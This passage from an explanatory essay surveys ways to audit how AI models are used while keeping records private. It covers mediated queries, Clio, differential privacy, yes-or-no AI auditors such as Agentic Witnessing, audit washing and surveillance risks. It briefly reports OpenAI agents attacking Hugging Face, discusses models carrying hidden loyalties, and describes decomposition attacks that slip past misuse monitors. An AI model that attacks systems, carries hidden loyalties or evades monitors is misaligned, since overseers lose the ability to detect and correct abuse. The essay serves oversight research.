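The paper lists intentional misuse among the risks that auditors should cover, including in a company's internal use of its own models. But the two lower levels would be weak protection against a principal who abuses a system. At the second level, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. They could read decision records and interview staff to check whether two officers normally approve requests to attack foreign networks, but an executive who kept one request out of those records would probably escape notice.

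The third level lets auditors examine any decision and interview everyone relevant. The fourth combines human inspectors with the tools from the earlier sections, including remote attestation and logs that reveal tampering. It also rewards whistleblowers who report stolen or unaccounted-for computing power. Brundage and colleagues think governments would probably have to take part at this level, partly because auditors would need access to national security information.

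The paper suggests limiting what any one auditor learns by having different people examine different parts of the company's operations. It also borrows from company mergers the idea of a "clean team", which sees confidential information but takes no part in decisions where that information could create a conflict of interest. The board might get the full report and the public a redacted one. An intelligence agency may still prefer arrangements in which outsiders never read the records.

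### Sending code instead of inspectors

In a mediated query, outsiders write a program, the record holder reviews and runs it, and they receive only the result. The Christchurch Call's project on recommender systems tried this in 2023. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the project's work with Dailymotion, a French video platform.

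1. Dailymotion used OpenMined's software to load its data onto a secure server. The data linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the platform's algorithm recommended it.
2. The company gave the researchers made-up data in the same format, so that they could write and test their program without seeing the real records.
3. The researchers proposed a question, which was whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. They submitted their code and an explanation of how it would answer the question.
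4. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and allowed the code to run on the real data.
5. The researchers received the answer: the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

Beers and Toner report that the arrangement avoided an extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data. They argue that researchers could use the same simple setup to analyse logs from any AI system and find trends in its behaviour, such as how often a chatbot gives toxic replies. The project is also closer to an audit of use than most model tests, since it drew on records of a service that people were using, though the researchers were still studying the algorithm.

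A regulator could use the method to count how many of the ten million instructions came from each office, or how many requests to attack a network lacked a second signature. It could then ask another question based on the answer, which would give it some of an inspector's flexibility. But the made-up data would contain only the kinds of entry the developer chose to imitate. A regulator who had never seen a real log might write a program that missed the phrases or file types staff used.

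The record holder also has a lot of control. Beers and Toner describe deployments in which the record holder could refuse any question, and they suggest that legislation may be necessary to override refusals. In the simple version, the outsider also has to trust the record holder to load the real data. OpenMined has proposed future versions that would check whether the record holder had deleted records or replaced the model.

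### Summaries written by a model

An AI model can also act as the intermediary by reading records and describing them only in groups. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, which Anthropic built to learn how people used its chatbot, Claude, without having employees read their conversations.

1. A model reads each conversation and notes features such as its topic, leaving out names and other private details.
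2. A program groups conversations whose notes have similar meanings.
3. A model writes a title and a short summary for each group, again without private details.
4. The system discards groups that have too few separate users or conversations, since a rare topic could point to one person.
5. A model checks the remaining summaries and removes any that might identify somebody. Staff then browse the groups, which the system arranges from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

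The researchers tested Clio on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. They also applied it to one million real conversations from Claude's free and individual paid plans. Clio can find patterns that nobody specified beforehand. One such pattern was a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, which was hard to see in any single conversation.

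Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the kinds of work people do with Claude. Google's system for its Recorder app, described earlier, uses a similar idea but runs inside secure enclaves and adds noise to the totals.

A regulator could learn from such summaries that an unusual share of the developer's instructions concerned journalists. But the accuracy figure is a poor guide to how well the system catches rarer abuses, because a system can describe the overall mix of topics almost perfectly and still misclassify the one conversation that matters. The minimum group size is a bigger problem. If three people around the chief executive sent the model thousands of improper instructions, a rule that hides any group with too few users could remove all of those instructions from the summary.

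Removing small groups doesn't give an exact guarantee of privacy either. Someone who knows most of the conversations in a group might work out what the others contain. Differential privacy can set a limit on how much anyone learns this way.

### Why differential privacy can't settle a single case

Take a log *D* and a second log *D*′ that is the same except for one added or missing entry. A program *M* is differentially private, with privacy parameter ε, if for every set of possible results *S*:

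P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

The rule has to hold in both directions. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. For a count, designers usually draw the noise so that large errors are exponentially less likely than small ones. At ε = 1, the count is off by 1 on average.

Suppose the regulator asks how many instructions requested a hidden loyalty, and the true answer is either zero or one. At ε = 1, the setting in the Recorder example, any published result is at most about 2.7 times as likely if the true count is one as if it is zero. If the regulator initially considered the two counts equally likely, the most incriminating result would raise its estimate of the probability of abuse only from 50% to 73%. If its initial estimate was 1%, the same result would raise it to 2.7%. Treating every published number above 0.5 as a sign of abuse would give the wrong answer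 about 30% of the time, whether or not the abuse had happened.

The same noise hardly affects a trend. If 10,000 instructions had asked the model to profile journalists, the published count would be within three of the true number 95% of the time, so the regulator could easily see whether the practice had doubled since the previous quarter.

Ten requests for a hidden loyalty would also stand out, as long as the noise protects only single entries. With a cut-off of five, the regulator would be wrong about 0.3% of the time. But designers often protect everything that one user contributes, because hiding one of a person's fifty messages would do little to protect her privacy. If the system had to protect an office that might send up to 20,000 instructions, the average error would rise to 20,000, and the regulator could no longer detect the ten requests. The program could reduce the noise by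 counting each office at most once, but then the regulator would again have to tell a count of one from zero.

Repeating the question doesn't avoid the limit. The regulator could average 100 answers to cancel out most of the noise, but the privacy parameters add up, so 100 answers at ε = 1 provide only the protection of ε = 100. Systems that cap the total would refuse most of those questions. Setting ε to 10 would nearly settle whether the request existed, because a result could be about 22,000 times more likely in one case than in the other, but it would also remove nearly all of the protection for that entry.

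The developer could still publish totals every quarter with noise added, so the public could follow how its model is used. If the totals changed suspiciously, an inspector bound by secrecy could read the records behind them.

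## The case for an AI auditor that answers only yes or no

A human inspector can't be made to forget a secret order she has read, so the government has to rely on her for the rest of her life not to reveal details such as the target's name. An AI auditor is an AI model that reads confidential material on an overseer's behalf and returns restricted answers. Its supporters argue that it can read the whole log while revealing almost nothing to the regulator, and that the operator can then erase the auditor. An article in Lawfare on a possible AI treaty between the United States and China similarly contrasts privacy-preserving checks with nuclear inspections, in which people have to look at the weapons systems.

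A model can also interpret ordinary language, which a fixed search can't. Like a human inspector, it could follow up on an odd entry such as the one about the March settings.

### A model in place of cryptography

The idea comes from *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025), by Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind. Cryptographers developed tools such as secure multi-party computation because people who distrust each other often have no third party they all trust. Shumailov and colleagues argue that a capable model could sometimes be that third party. The participants would agree on the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs, and then each would supply its private data.

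One of their examples is close to an audit. A regulator wants to know whether a business stores its customers' data safely, and the business wants to keep its systems secret. They agree to ask a model whether a break-in would endanger the customers. The model examines the code and the database, and the system around it releases only "YES" or "NO". Cryptography alone can't do this, because nobody knows how to write "endanger the customers" as a set of equations.

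The arrangement works only if the model retains nothing between uses, the surrounding system controls everything that enters and leaves, and both sides accept the model as competent and honest. Shumailov and colleagues say each condition was only partly achievable in early 2025. For example, NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips had no built-in way to guarantee that a model kept nothing from its last job, so an operator might have to switch the machine off and on between audits.

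They also concede that the guarantee is weaker than a mathematical proof. They asked one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to check whether the points of a network were coloured so that no two linked points matched. It was right only 35% of the time, but it wrote correct code for the same check more often than that. That model is now old, but the result suggests that an ordinary program should check things like whether an approval carries two signatures, and the model should handle questions that nobody can turn into a program.

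*NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes a similar scheme for selling inventions. An inventor who describes an idea to a buyer risks the buyer using it without paying, so AI agents inside an enclave would assess the invention without automatically revealing it. In the paper's economic model, the scheme tolerates a fair amount of error by the agents, partly because caps limit what they can spend. A regulator has no equivalent way to limit the harm from a missed abuse.

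### How Agentic Witnessing works, step by step

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) gives a much more detailed design with three AI agents. The verifier works for the overseer, the prover works for the audited party, and the auditor sits between them in an enclave. If the overseer is a regulator and the audited party is a developer, a session would run as follows.

1. The developer signs a ticket that sets the limits of the session, for example 40 questions from the regulator and 50 requests for data by the auditor on each question.
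2. The developer starts the auditor, whose source code is public. Both sides use remote attestation to check that the enclave has loaded that code.
3. The developer hashes every file in its records, then hashes the list of hashes. This last hash fixes the records for the whole session.
4. The regulator's agent breaks a broad question into narrow ones and sends them one at a time, choosing each in light of the previous answer.
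5. The auditor lists, searches and reads files through a simple interface that the developer runs. It checks each file against the hash from step 3 and stops the audit if they differ.
6. The auditor answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A filter blocks anything else, and the regulator receives no explanation.
7. The auditor and the developer both sign a hash chain of the auditor's requests and the data it received. The signed transcript therefore fixes what the auditor read before it answered.
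8. At the end, the auditor writes a full report of its reasoning and encrypts it so that only the developer can open it.

The last step shows the reasons to the audited party but not to the overseer. Rowstron expects the developer to use the report in court if anyone disputes the audit. A court could presumably also order the developer to open it.

The limits in step 1 suit a codebase better than the developer's log. With 40 questions and 50 requests for each, the auditor can make 2,000 requests. In a log of ten million entries, it would have to depend on the search function, which the developer runs. Rowstron's auditor stops if it opens a file and finds that an earlier search should have returned it. But if the search leaves out an entry and nothing else points to it, the auditor has no reason to open it. A regulator would do better to load the whole log into the enclave and let the auditor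 search it there.

### What 80 bits can reveal

An answer chosen from four options carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. A session of *K* questions therefore reveals at most 2*K* bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits, or ten bytes. The limit holds however the regulator words its questions, because 40 answers can form only 4⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁰ different sequences.

This is far too little to copy source code or a model's weights. Extracting a 256-bit encryption key would take at least 128 questions. But some of the secrets in the developer's log are short. Singling out one entry among ten million takes about 23 bits, and 80 bits are enough to spell a 17-letter name. A regulator that wanted to identify an intelligence target could ask about the name one letter at a time and stay within its budget.

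Somebody has to check the questions as well as count them. Rowstron suggests that the developer could approve each one before the auditor answers, but this would tell the developer what the regulator suspects. A judge could approve them instead. The limit on questions should also apply across all sessions that use the same records, since four sessions would allow up to 320 bits, more than enough to reveal the encryption key.

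The calculation leaves out how long the auditor takes to answer, which might also reveal information. Rowstron proposes a fixed delay for each answer, such as 20 minutes, but did not build it. At 20 minutes each, forty questions would take more than 13 hours.

### An audit of 21 published codebases

Rowstron tested the system on 21 computer science papers with published code. The regulator's agent received the paper, and the auditor treated the code as private. As a negative control, Rowstron repeated every audit with a paper chosen at random from the other 20. He also had Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool, review the original answers with full access to the code and papers.

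| Question about the code | Answers with the right paper | Answers with the wrong paper | Answers Gemini CLI disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it implement what the paper describes? | 18 yes, 2 partial, 1 no | 21 no | 0 |
| Is there good evidence that it produced the paper's results? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no | 0 |
| Is it complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 6 changed | 5 |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 4 changed | 2 |
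| Are its cryptographic components correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 9 changed | 4 |

The first two rows are encouraging. The auditor rejected every wrong paper, and its five unexpected answers about the right papers seemed correct when Rowstron checked them. One repository, for instance, lacked the main parts of the system it was supposed to contain. In a separate test on Rowstron's own project, the auditor detected that a draft of the paper described a question budget he had not yet programmed.

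The other three questions concern only the code, so the paper should hardly affect them. Yet 19 of the 63 answers (30%) changed, according to Rowstron's detailed results, though his summary gives 18. Rowstron thinks most of these were borderline cases and recommends reading the full verdict, which the regulator's agent writes from the answers it receives. An overseer who acted on the one-word result could have reached a different conclusion by running the audit again.

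Erasing the auditor's memory between questions also had a drawback. The auditor described one codebase as complete, while Gemini CLI found that some of the codebase's source files contained no working logic. Rowstron attributes the difference partly to Gemini CLI having access to all the questions and the paper at once.

Gemini CLI flagged problems with 11 of the 105 answers, but in three of those it reached the same answer and disagreed only with the reasons. This check is weak evidence of accuracy because Gemini CLI used the same underlying model as the auditor. Rowstron did not check every statement by hand.

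The design's privacy protections are also largely untested. Rowstron's computer had no suitable enclave, so he simulated one. All the results depended on Gemini 3 Pro, which ran on Google's servers, so Google received whatever the auditor read. That didn't matter for published code, but no intelligence agency would let an outside company read its instructions. Rowstron describes a private mode, in which a small open model runs entirely inside the enclave, but reports no results for it. The experiment audited software rather than records of what anyone had asked an AI to do.

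### Open models in a real enclave

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a related system built on real enclave hardware, with open models of seven to nine billion parameters. The models answer in free text, which allows much richer questions but makes leaks harder to prevent. Without defenses, they disclosed protected details in 49% to 100% of their answers to questions designed to extract them. Duddu and He retrained the models to resist such questions and had a model from another company check each answer and rewrite any that leaked. This reduced the rate to 4% or less.

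Even 4% would be too high for a log containing informants' names. A filter that passes only four fixed words avoids the problem, except for what the regulator can learn from the answers.

Reading every record also takes time. Duddu and He measured about two to three seconds per record, and they consider it impractical to scan more than 100,000 records per query. One fixed question per quarter would still be feasible, since three to five machines working at that speed could put it to all ten million entries. Forty questions, each depending on the last answer, would need roughly 100 to 160 machines. The regulator may have to choose between an auditor that reads every entry once and one that asks a series of follow-up questions about a few thousand.

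### Nine real abuses among 10,000 flags

Suppose ten of the log's ten million entries are instructions that ask for a hidden loyalty. An AI auditor reads the whole log, catches 90% of the real abuses and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent entries.

True flags: 10 × 0.9 = 9

False flags: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flag in 1,100 would be real. A single yes-or-no answer for the quarter would be useless, because the auditor would flag something in any log of this size, including an innocent developer's. For an innocent log to have a 95% chance of a "no", the auditor could wrongly flag only about one entry in 200 million. Publishing the number of flags wouldn't help much, because chance alone would move the total by about 100 in either direction, enough to hide nine real abuses.

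The assumed error rates may also be optimistic. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models records of AI agents' work, some with one detail carefully altered. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records and 42% of the clean ones. Spotting a careful alteration is a different task from recognising a forbidden request, and probably a harder one. Still, a 5% error rate would produce 500,000 false flags in the developer's log.

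Dai and colleagues also found that the models overrated their own evidence, claiming independent support for 18 to 55 percentage points more of their citations than had it. A regulator who receives only "true" or "false" can't notice this.

Somebody therefore has to review the flags. A second model could review them first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first model's, about eight real abuses and ten false alarms would remain. But two models will often misjudge the same entries, such as a researcher's legitimate questions about how to detect hidden loyalties, so the list would probably be much longer.

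The developer's staff could review the rest without exposing anything new, but they would be judging their own employer. Court-appointed inspectors would be a better choice. At ten minutes per entry, four inspectors could review all 10,000 flags within the quarter. They would see some secrets, but nobody would have to read the other 99.9% of the log's ten million entries, and the flags would give the inspectors a much better idea of where to look.

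### Auditing a judgement that a model made

In Agentic Witnessing, a model judges the records. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers how to audit a model's judgement. A public agency uses AI to help score grant proposals and keeps the scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. A rejected applicant may still want evidence that the agency applied its declared rules to the proposal she submitted.

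The agency would hash the applicant's original file, remove hidden text and other invisible content, and hash the cleaned version. A model in an enclave would score the cleaned version, and the enclave would sign a record linking both hashes, the model, the rules, the score and the time. On appeal, an auditor could compare this record with a list of approved models and rules the agency published in advance. A human panel would still decide who gets the money.

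Bicakci says the record would show which model and rules produced the score, but not that the score was fair. The proposal is a design that has not been tested in an experiment, but it is closer to an audit of use than the codebase experiment because it concerns how a public body applied AI to real cases. The same kind of record could support an AI auditor's answers by letting the regulator check which model had answered "false" and the developer check that nobody had changed the question.

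### If the audited party tries to mislead the auditor

The audited party controls the records the model reads and may try to use them to mislead it. Rowstron's main defence is to freeze the records before the questions begin, so that any attempt remains in the files and the signed transcript. The regulator can also ask the auditor to look for signs of manipulation.

Rowstron accepts that an attempt could still succeed and produce a clean result. The defence works mainly as a deterrent. The developer keeps both the transcript and the only key to the auditor's reasoning, so the defence would deter an executive only if she thought a court might see that material.

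Bicakci would first clean the documents on the agency's own system, outside the enclave, and list everything suspicious in a report so that the agency couldn't quietly remove inconvenient text. The developer's log should instead be cleaned inside the enclave, where the developer couldn't alter the result.

### Who chooses the auditing model

In Rowstron's prototype, the audited party supplies the account for whichever outside model it prefers. For the developer in the example, the obvious choice would be its own model. No outside company would then see the data, and the model may be the most capable one available. But the developer could have trained it to overlook certain requests. If somebody had already built a hidden loyalty into it, the regulator would be using a compromised model to investigate that model's own history. METR faced a milder version of this problem at OpenAI, where it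 relied on one of the models involved in the attack to analyse the transcripts.

Shumailov and colleagues propose that both sides agree on the model once it has been vetted for backdoors, and suggest that a neutral party could run it. They also describe a dilemma between open and closed models. Full attestation in an enclave effectively requires an open model, since both sides need to inspect what is running, but the developer could then run the same model privately and learn which wordings it misses. A competitor's closed model would be harder to test in this way, but the regulator would know less about what was in it.

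The regulator also shouldn't let the developer control the list of approved models. Bicakci sees the same conflict of interest in the grant agency and would prefer an independent body to keep its list. For the developer's log, such a body could vet several models from different companies and pick one at random after the developer had committed to the quarter's records. The developer could still practise on the open models, but to be safe it would have to fool every model on the list. A second model could then check a sample of the entries, and the inspectors could start with those where the two models gave different answers.

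## The case that these techniques give false assurance

Suppose every technique described so far works. The developer's log is complete, an honest AI auditor reads all of it, and the regulator receives a signed "false" when it asks whether anyone requested a hidden loyalty. Some critics would still worry about audit washing, in which an organisation uses an audit to gain a reputation for good conduct that it hasn't earned. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* compares this to greenwashing and warns that a bad audit can excuse the harms it was supposed to reduce. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) say in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that current approaches to auditing AI "can be actively harmful".

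Most of these critics were writing about ordinary audits of algorithms, models and companies, not sealed audits of how people use AI. Many of their arguments also apply to sealed audits, some more strongly because fewer people see the evidence.

### Finding an abuse without being able to stop it

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, question the assumption that people who can see inside a system can control it. They describe ten limits of transparency. One is that exposure often works through shame, which has little effect on people powerful enough to ignore it. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, have so far withstood demands for openness. If corruption continues after everybody knows about it, the public may become more cynical.

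In 2018, for example, Facebook (now Meta) commissioned an audit of its civil rights record under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, led the audit. The final report, published in 2020, called the company's decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump a significant setback for civil rights. Facebook's chief operating officer promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all. A year later, disclosures by the whistleblower Frances Haugen revived many of the same criticisms. According to the German Marshall Fund, the auditors showed the necessary independence, but nothing obliged Facebook to act on their findings.

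A sealed audit could leave an overseer in a weaker position than Murphy, whose report gave the public 89 pages to debate. A regulator that receives only the answer "true" can't show anyone the instruction, name the official who sent it or explain to a legislature why it matters.

Defenders of auditing can cite cases that ended in penalties. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses a review by Birhane and colleagues, who found that AI audits outside academia often lead to significant sanctions, such as the UK Information Commissioner's Office's fine against TikTok for misusing children's data. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which examines audits of software for interpreting DNA evidence, treats an audit as one part of a longer process in which the organisation must answer for the results.

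This reply works when the overseer can impose a penalty. The rules could state in advance that an answer of "true" entitles a judge to open the matching entries, and that a developer who refuses will lose its government contracts. The judge could check those entries against the developer's earlier commitments to confirm that nobody had altered them. But the reply fails if the person giving the orders also controls the prosecutors and the courts, because the people who learned the audit's result could not act on it.

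### Mistaking a narrow check for general approval

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors can't examine a model rigorously if they see only its outputs. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* draws on their work and explains that access to a model's internal workings lets auditors use more powerful tests, and that knowing how a company trained the model helps them work out why it misbehaves. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only send it queries did not.

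Sceptics can make a similar argument about audits of use, where a regulator limited to 40 yes-or-no questions can't browse the log for abuses nobody anticipated. In many designs, the developer also has some influence over the questions because it has to approve them.

The public may then take a pass on one question as approval of the whole organisation. The German Marshall Fund gives the example of Google, which had to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. Such assessments compare a company's conduct with its own goals, not with an independent standard. Google's assessment suggested perfect compliance, even though several courts had ruled against the company during the same period, in cases that included possible violations of federal wiretapping law.

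New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* cites studies suggesting that an audit can satisfy the law without fully assessing bias. Cryptographic audits can also give false assurance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model could pass such an audit with over 99% accuracy and then score below 30% on new data of the same kind.

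Critics raised similar concerns about the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The outside researchers had seven agreed questions to answer, and they couldn't run the main model involved. In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the team couldn't examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. Another argued that OpenAI had gained the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny, and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

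Those are opinions from a forum, but METR also wants investigators to have more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks they should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour and interview staff. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

Other readers replied that the investigation was much better than relying on OpenAI's account alone. Its report was 91 pages long, while OpenAI's own was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The case shows how a company can limit an investigation, but there is little sign that this one displaced a broader inquiry. Goyal and colleagues call it the only external investigation, and note that the attack didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's AI safety law,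 which covers a narrow set of incidents.

Supporters of limited access also dispute how much it weakens an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) considers querying a model and seeing its outputs a necessary minimum, and points out that this shows how the system behaves, with less risk to the company than deeper access. Goyal and colleagues tested the question by training small neural networks to act as auditors and varying the auditors' access to a model's internals, the number of queries they could make, and their size.

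- When the auditor had to measure how differently a model treated two groups, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access.
- When it had to catch a developer who reported the model's answer to a different input, deeper access made the decisive difference.
- When it had to detect lies by large language models, a first look at the internal workings was crucial. Going further helped less, and sometimes didn't help at all with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

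All three tasks tested models rather than logs, and the first two used only small classifiers, so the results don't show how much of a log an overseer needs to see. They do suggest that limited access weakens an audit most when the audited party is trying to cheat, which an audit of abuse has to allow for.

Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal ways to give auditors deeper access while a model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so they don't reject privacy tools. AI auditors like the one Rowstron designed could also widen the range of questions an audit can address.

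These replies mostly address the complaint about access, since better tools can let auditors examine more. But the tools don't stop the audited party from influencing the questions, or the public from reading too much into the answer. Brundage and colleagues, who strongly support auditing, acknowledge that audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. They recommend either stating which kinds of deception an audit doesn't cover or paying for unusually deep access and intensive testing. In the running example, the certificate could read: "We searched for requests to build a hidden loyalty. We did not look for requests to profile journalists."

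### Records that should simply be public

Another objection is that structured transparency treats secrecy as legitimate too readily. Developers have real trade secrets, but *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* notes that they may also hide training data to avoid copyright claims or to conceal that they mishandled it. Similarly, a government official might classify an instruction because it names an informant or because it is illegal, and a sealed audit would keep it secret in either case.

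In *Transparency's AI Problem*, Bloch-Wehba (2021) argues that American public-records law already does a poor job of holding government accountable for its use of algorithms. She blames official secrecy, the transfer of public work to private companies, those companies' influence, and a system that relies on people to request records. Sealed audits could give agencies another reason to refuse those requests. If a journalist asked for the instructions an agency had given an AI system, the agency could reply that an auditor had already confirmed that the instructions complied with the rules.

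Disclosure also lets people challenge uses of AI that would pass an audit. Suppose the developer's rules allow government customers to use the model to monitor peaceful protesters. Every request might follow those rules and pass the audit, but voters could object to the rule only if somebody published it. A protester who wanted to sue would also need to know that the agency had monitored her, and she couldn't learn that from a regulator's report that only confirmed the rules were followed.

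Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious company could train an algorithm on people's online activity using perfect encryption and differential privacy, then use what it learned to manipulate them. Those people would be harmed even though nobody had seen their data. Trask and colleagues therefore call the tools "morally agnostic". They also remark, without elaborating, that perhaps nobody should fully solve the copy problem. One reason to agree is that whistleblowers such as Haugen depend on being able to copy documents.

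Proponents mainly respond that structured transparency can enforce whatever flow of information people choose, which could include publication. They also hope that audits without disclosure could create new checks and balances. *Ensuring mutual privacy* finds the view that evaluations should be open to public scrutiny compelling, but recommends adjusting the degree of openness to the sensitivity of the material.

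Some secrecy also protects the overseer. Volkswagen built software that recognised the official emissions test from details such as the car's speed and the position of its steering wheel, and weakened the emissions controls when the car wasn't being tested. Staff who knew a regulator's search terms could cheat in a similar way.

Some sealed audits are compatible with much more disclosure, as their defenders say, but the objection still applies if the audited party decides what to publish. A law could instead require the developer to disclose its standing instructions, its approval rules and which agencies use the model, with narrow exceptions that a judge must approve. The sealed audit would cover only the remaining records, and the secrecy of each could expire on a set date, as with the surveillance orders discussed earlier.

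### Cheaper and less visible surveillance

A civil libertarian might object even to a perfectly enforced audit, because a government could use the same system to search everybody's conversations. Ananny and Crawford point out that authorities have long used visibility to control people. New York City's 18th-century "Lantern Laws" required Black, mixed-race and Indigenous slaves to carry lamps after dark unless a white person accompanied them.

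AI makes mass searches far cheaper. Suppose a government required chat services to search a billion messages a day inside enclaves and report only the matches. At 30 seconds a message, reading them all would take about a million people working eight-hour days. At the ordinary GPU price from the Cambridge study, a small AI model could read them for about $240,000 a day if each message were 200 tokens long. Enclaves would add to the cost, but probably not enough to deter a large state. If the model wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent messages, as in the earlier example, it would flag about a million of them every day.

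The search would also be harder to notice. A surveillance agency with a million readers would struggle to keep its work secret, and some readers might refuse to take part. An AI auditor in an enclave needs very few staff, and none of them has to see the messages. The same worry, that a few people could use AI to do what once required the cooperation of many, motivated audits of AI use.

Privacy protections could even make such a system easier to defend politically. Trask and colleagues use bomb-sniffing dogs as an example of structured transparency, because a dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it. But dogs make it practical to check far more bags than guards could open. Officials could also redirect an AI auditor from terrorists to union organisers by changing its instructions, which they couldn't easily do with a dog trained to find explosives.

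The best reply is that overseers can restrict these audits to people who exercise power. The developer's log contains instructions from its own staff and a few government customers, not conversations with the public. Technical safeguards such as published policies and shared keys could help too. For household electricity data, Trask and colleagues suggest giving some control to outside groups that are unlikely to help a company misuse it, such as privacy campaigners. Campaigners could also hold a key to the audit system.

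Defenders can also argue that the alternative is often worse, because a narrow search with a published question would reveal less than the bulk disclosures courts have already ordered.

That comparison is fair when a court would otherwise demand the whole archive, but easier searches could also encourage governments to examine records they would previously have left alone. The technical safeguards also have gaps. A published policy may not determine what the model looks for, as was the case with Google's Recorder system. An intelligence agency would probably classify its search terms, and a new law could order every keyholder to cooperate.

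The reply is therefore convincing only for audits that examine only the instructions officials and company staff give to AI systems. Even for those audits, the law would need to keep these records separate from the public's conversations and forbid investigators from using an audit to search for information about private citizens mentioned in the instructions.

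## Can the questions that matter be put as checkable claims?

An overseer worried about abuse of power usually wants to know why a model was used. A legislature might ask whether the government used the developer's model last quarter to entrench itself in office. Enclaves and proofs, however, check exact statements, such as whether two officers signed a request. Rowstron calls the distance between such questions and such statements a semantic gap. People who favour proofs hope to narrow the question until a program can answer it, while people who favour inspectors or AI auditors think that answering it takes judgement. Sceptics suspect that the narrower question leaves out what the overseer needed to know.

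### From one question to four claims

The legislature first has to define entrenchment. Governments also try to stay in office by legitimate means, such as building hospitals, so the question has to be about improper means, such as harassing critics or interfering with an election. The legislature could then ask the developer to support four claims.

The claim "No instruction asked the model to profile a journalist, a judge or an opposition candidate" gives an AI auditor something definite to look for. But *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the set of harmful intentions as unknowable in advance, so the list will have gaps. Innocent requests would also make the claim false. For example, police protecting a threatened judge may need a profile of her.

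One claim to check might be that two named officers approved every request that concerned an election, a court or a politician. A program can check the signatures, but somebody has to decide which requests concern an election. The claim also doesn't cover whether the officers should have approved the requests, and their signatures mean little if both owe their jobs to the president.

A program can check the claim "Only the electoral commission used the model on the voter roll" against the office recorded beside each instruction to the model. The claim doesn't cover what the commission did with the roll, so it would still be true if a minister asked a friend there to run a search for him.

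One claim that could be checked is "At least 95% of the computing power went to projects in the published budget." This would help against a secret attempt to train a new model, which takes a lot of computing power. But it could miss a small project, since 5,000 instructions would be only 0.05% of the quarter's ten million. Users also write the labels that assign each job to a project, so they could mislabel a job.

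A government could satisfy all four claims and still abuse the model. Suppose one office asks for a list of companies that advertise in certain newspapers, another asks which companies filed their taxes late, and a third asks for a standard letter announcing a tax audit. Each request looks routine, but together they would help the government punish companies that advertise in newspapers that criticize it.

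Researchers who study the misuse of AI services call this splitting of tasks decomposition. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a monitor must consider requests together to stop it, and that this requires further evidence, such as reliable links between a user's identities. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a monitor that looks across many users' requests, but split-up tasks still often got past it. Both papers used test tasks, not an organisation's real log.

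An auditor of the developer's log would have some advantages over these monitors. Staff log in under their own names, and the auditor can look back over the whole quarter instead of judging each request as it arrives. But ten million entries form about 50 trillion pairs, so somebody has to choose which entries the auditor reads together.

### What a log can show about purpose

*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) defines an action as being for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. In the paper's example, a hospital doctor sends a patient's X-ray to a private practice that he owns. He might want a diagnosis or a fee, and the hospital's records would look the same either way, so an auditor who sees only his actions can never be certain of his purpose.

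But the auditor can sometimes rule out a purpose. Tschantz and colleagues model the doctor's situation as a set of states, the actions open to him in each, their probable results, and a score for how well each action serves the purpose. The auditor then works out which plans have the highest expected score. If none of the best plans for treating the patient includes sending the X-ray, the doctor didn't send it for treatment. Plans also can't contain redundant steps, such as sending the X-ray to the practice for diagnosis when it already showed what was wrong.

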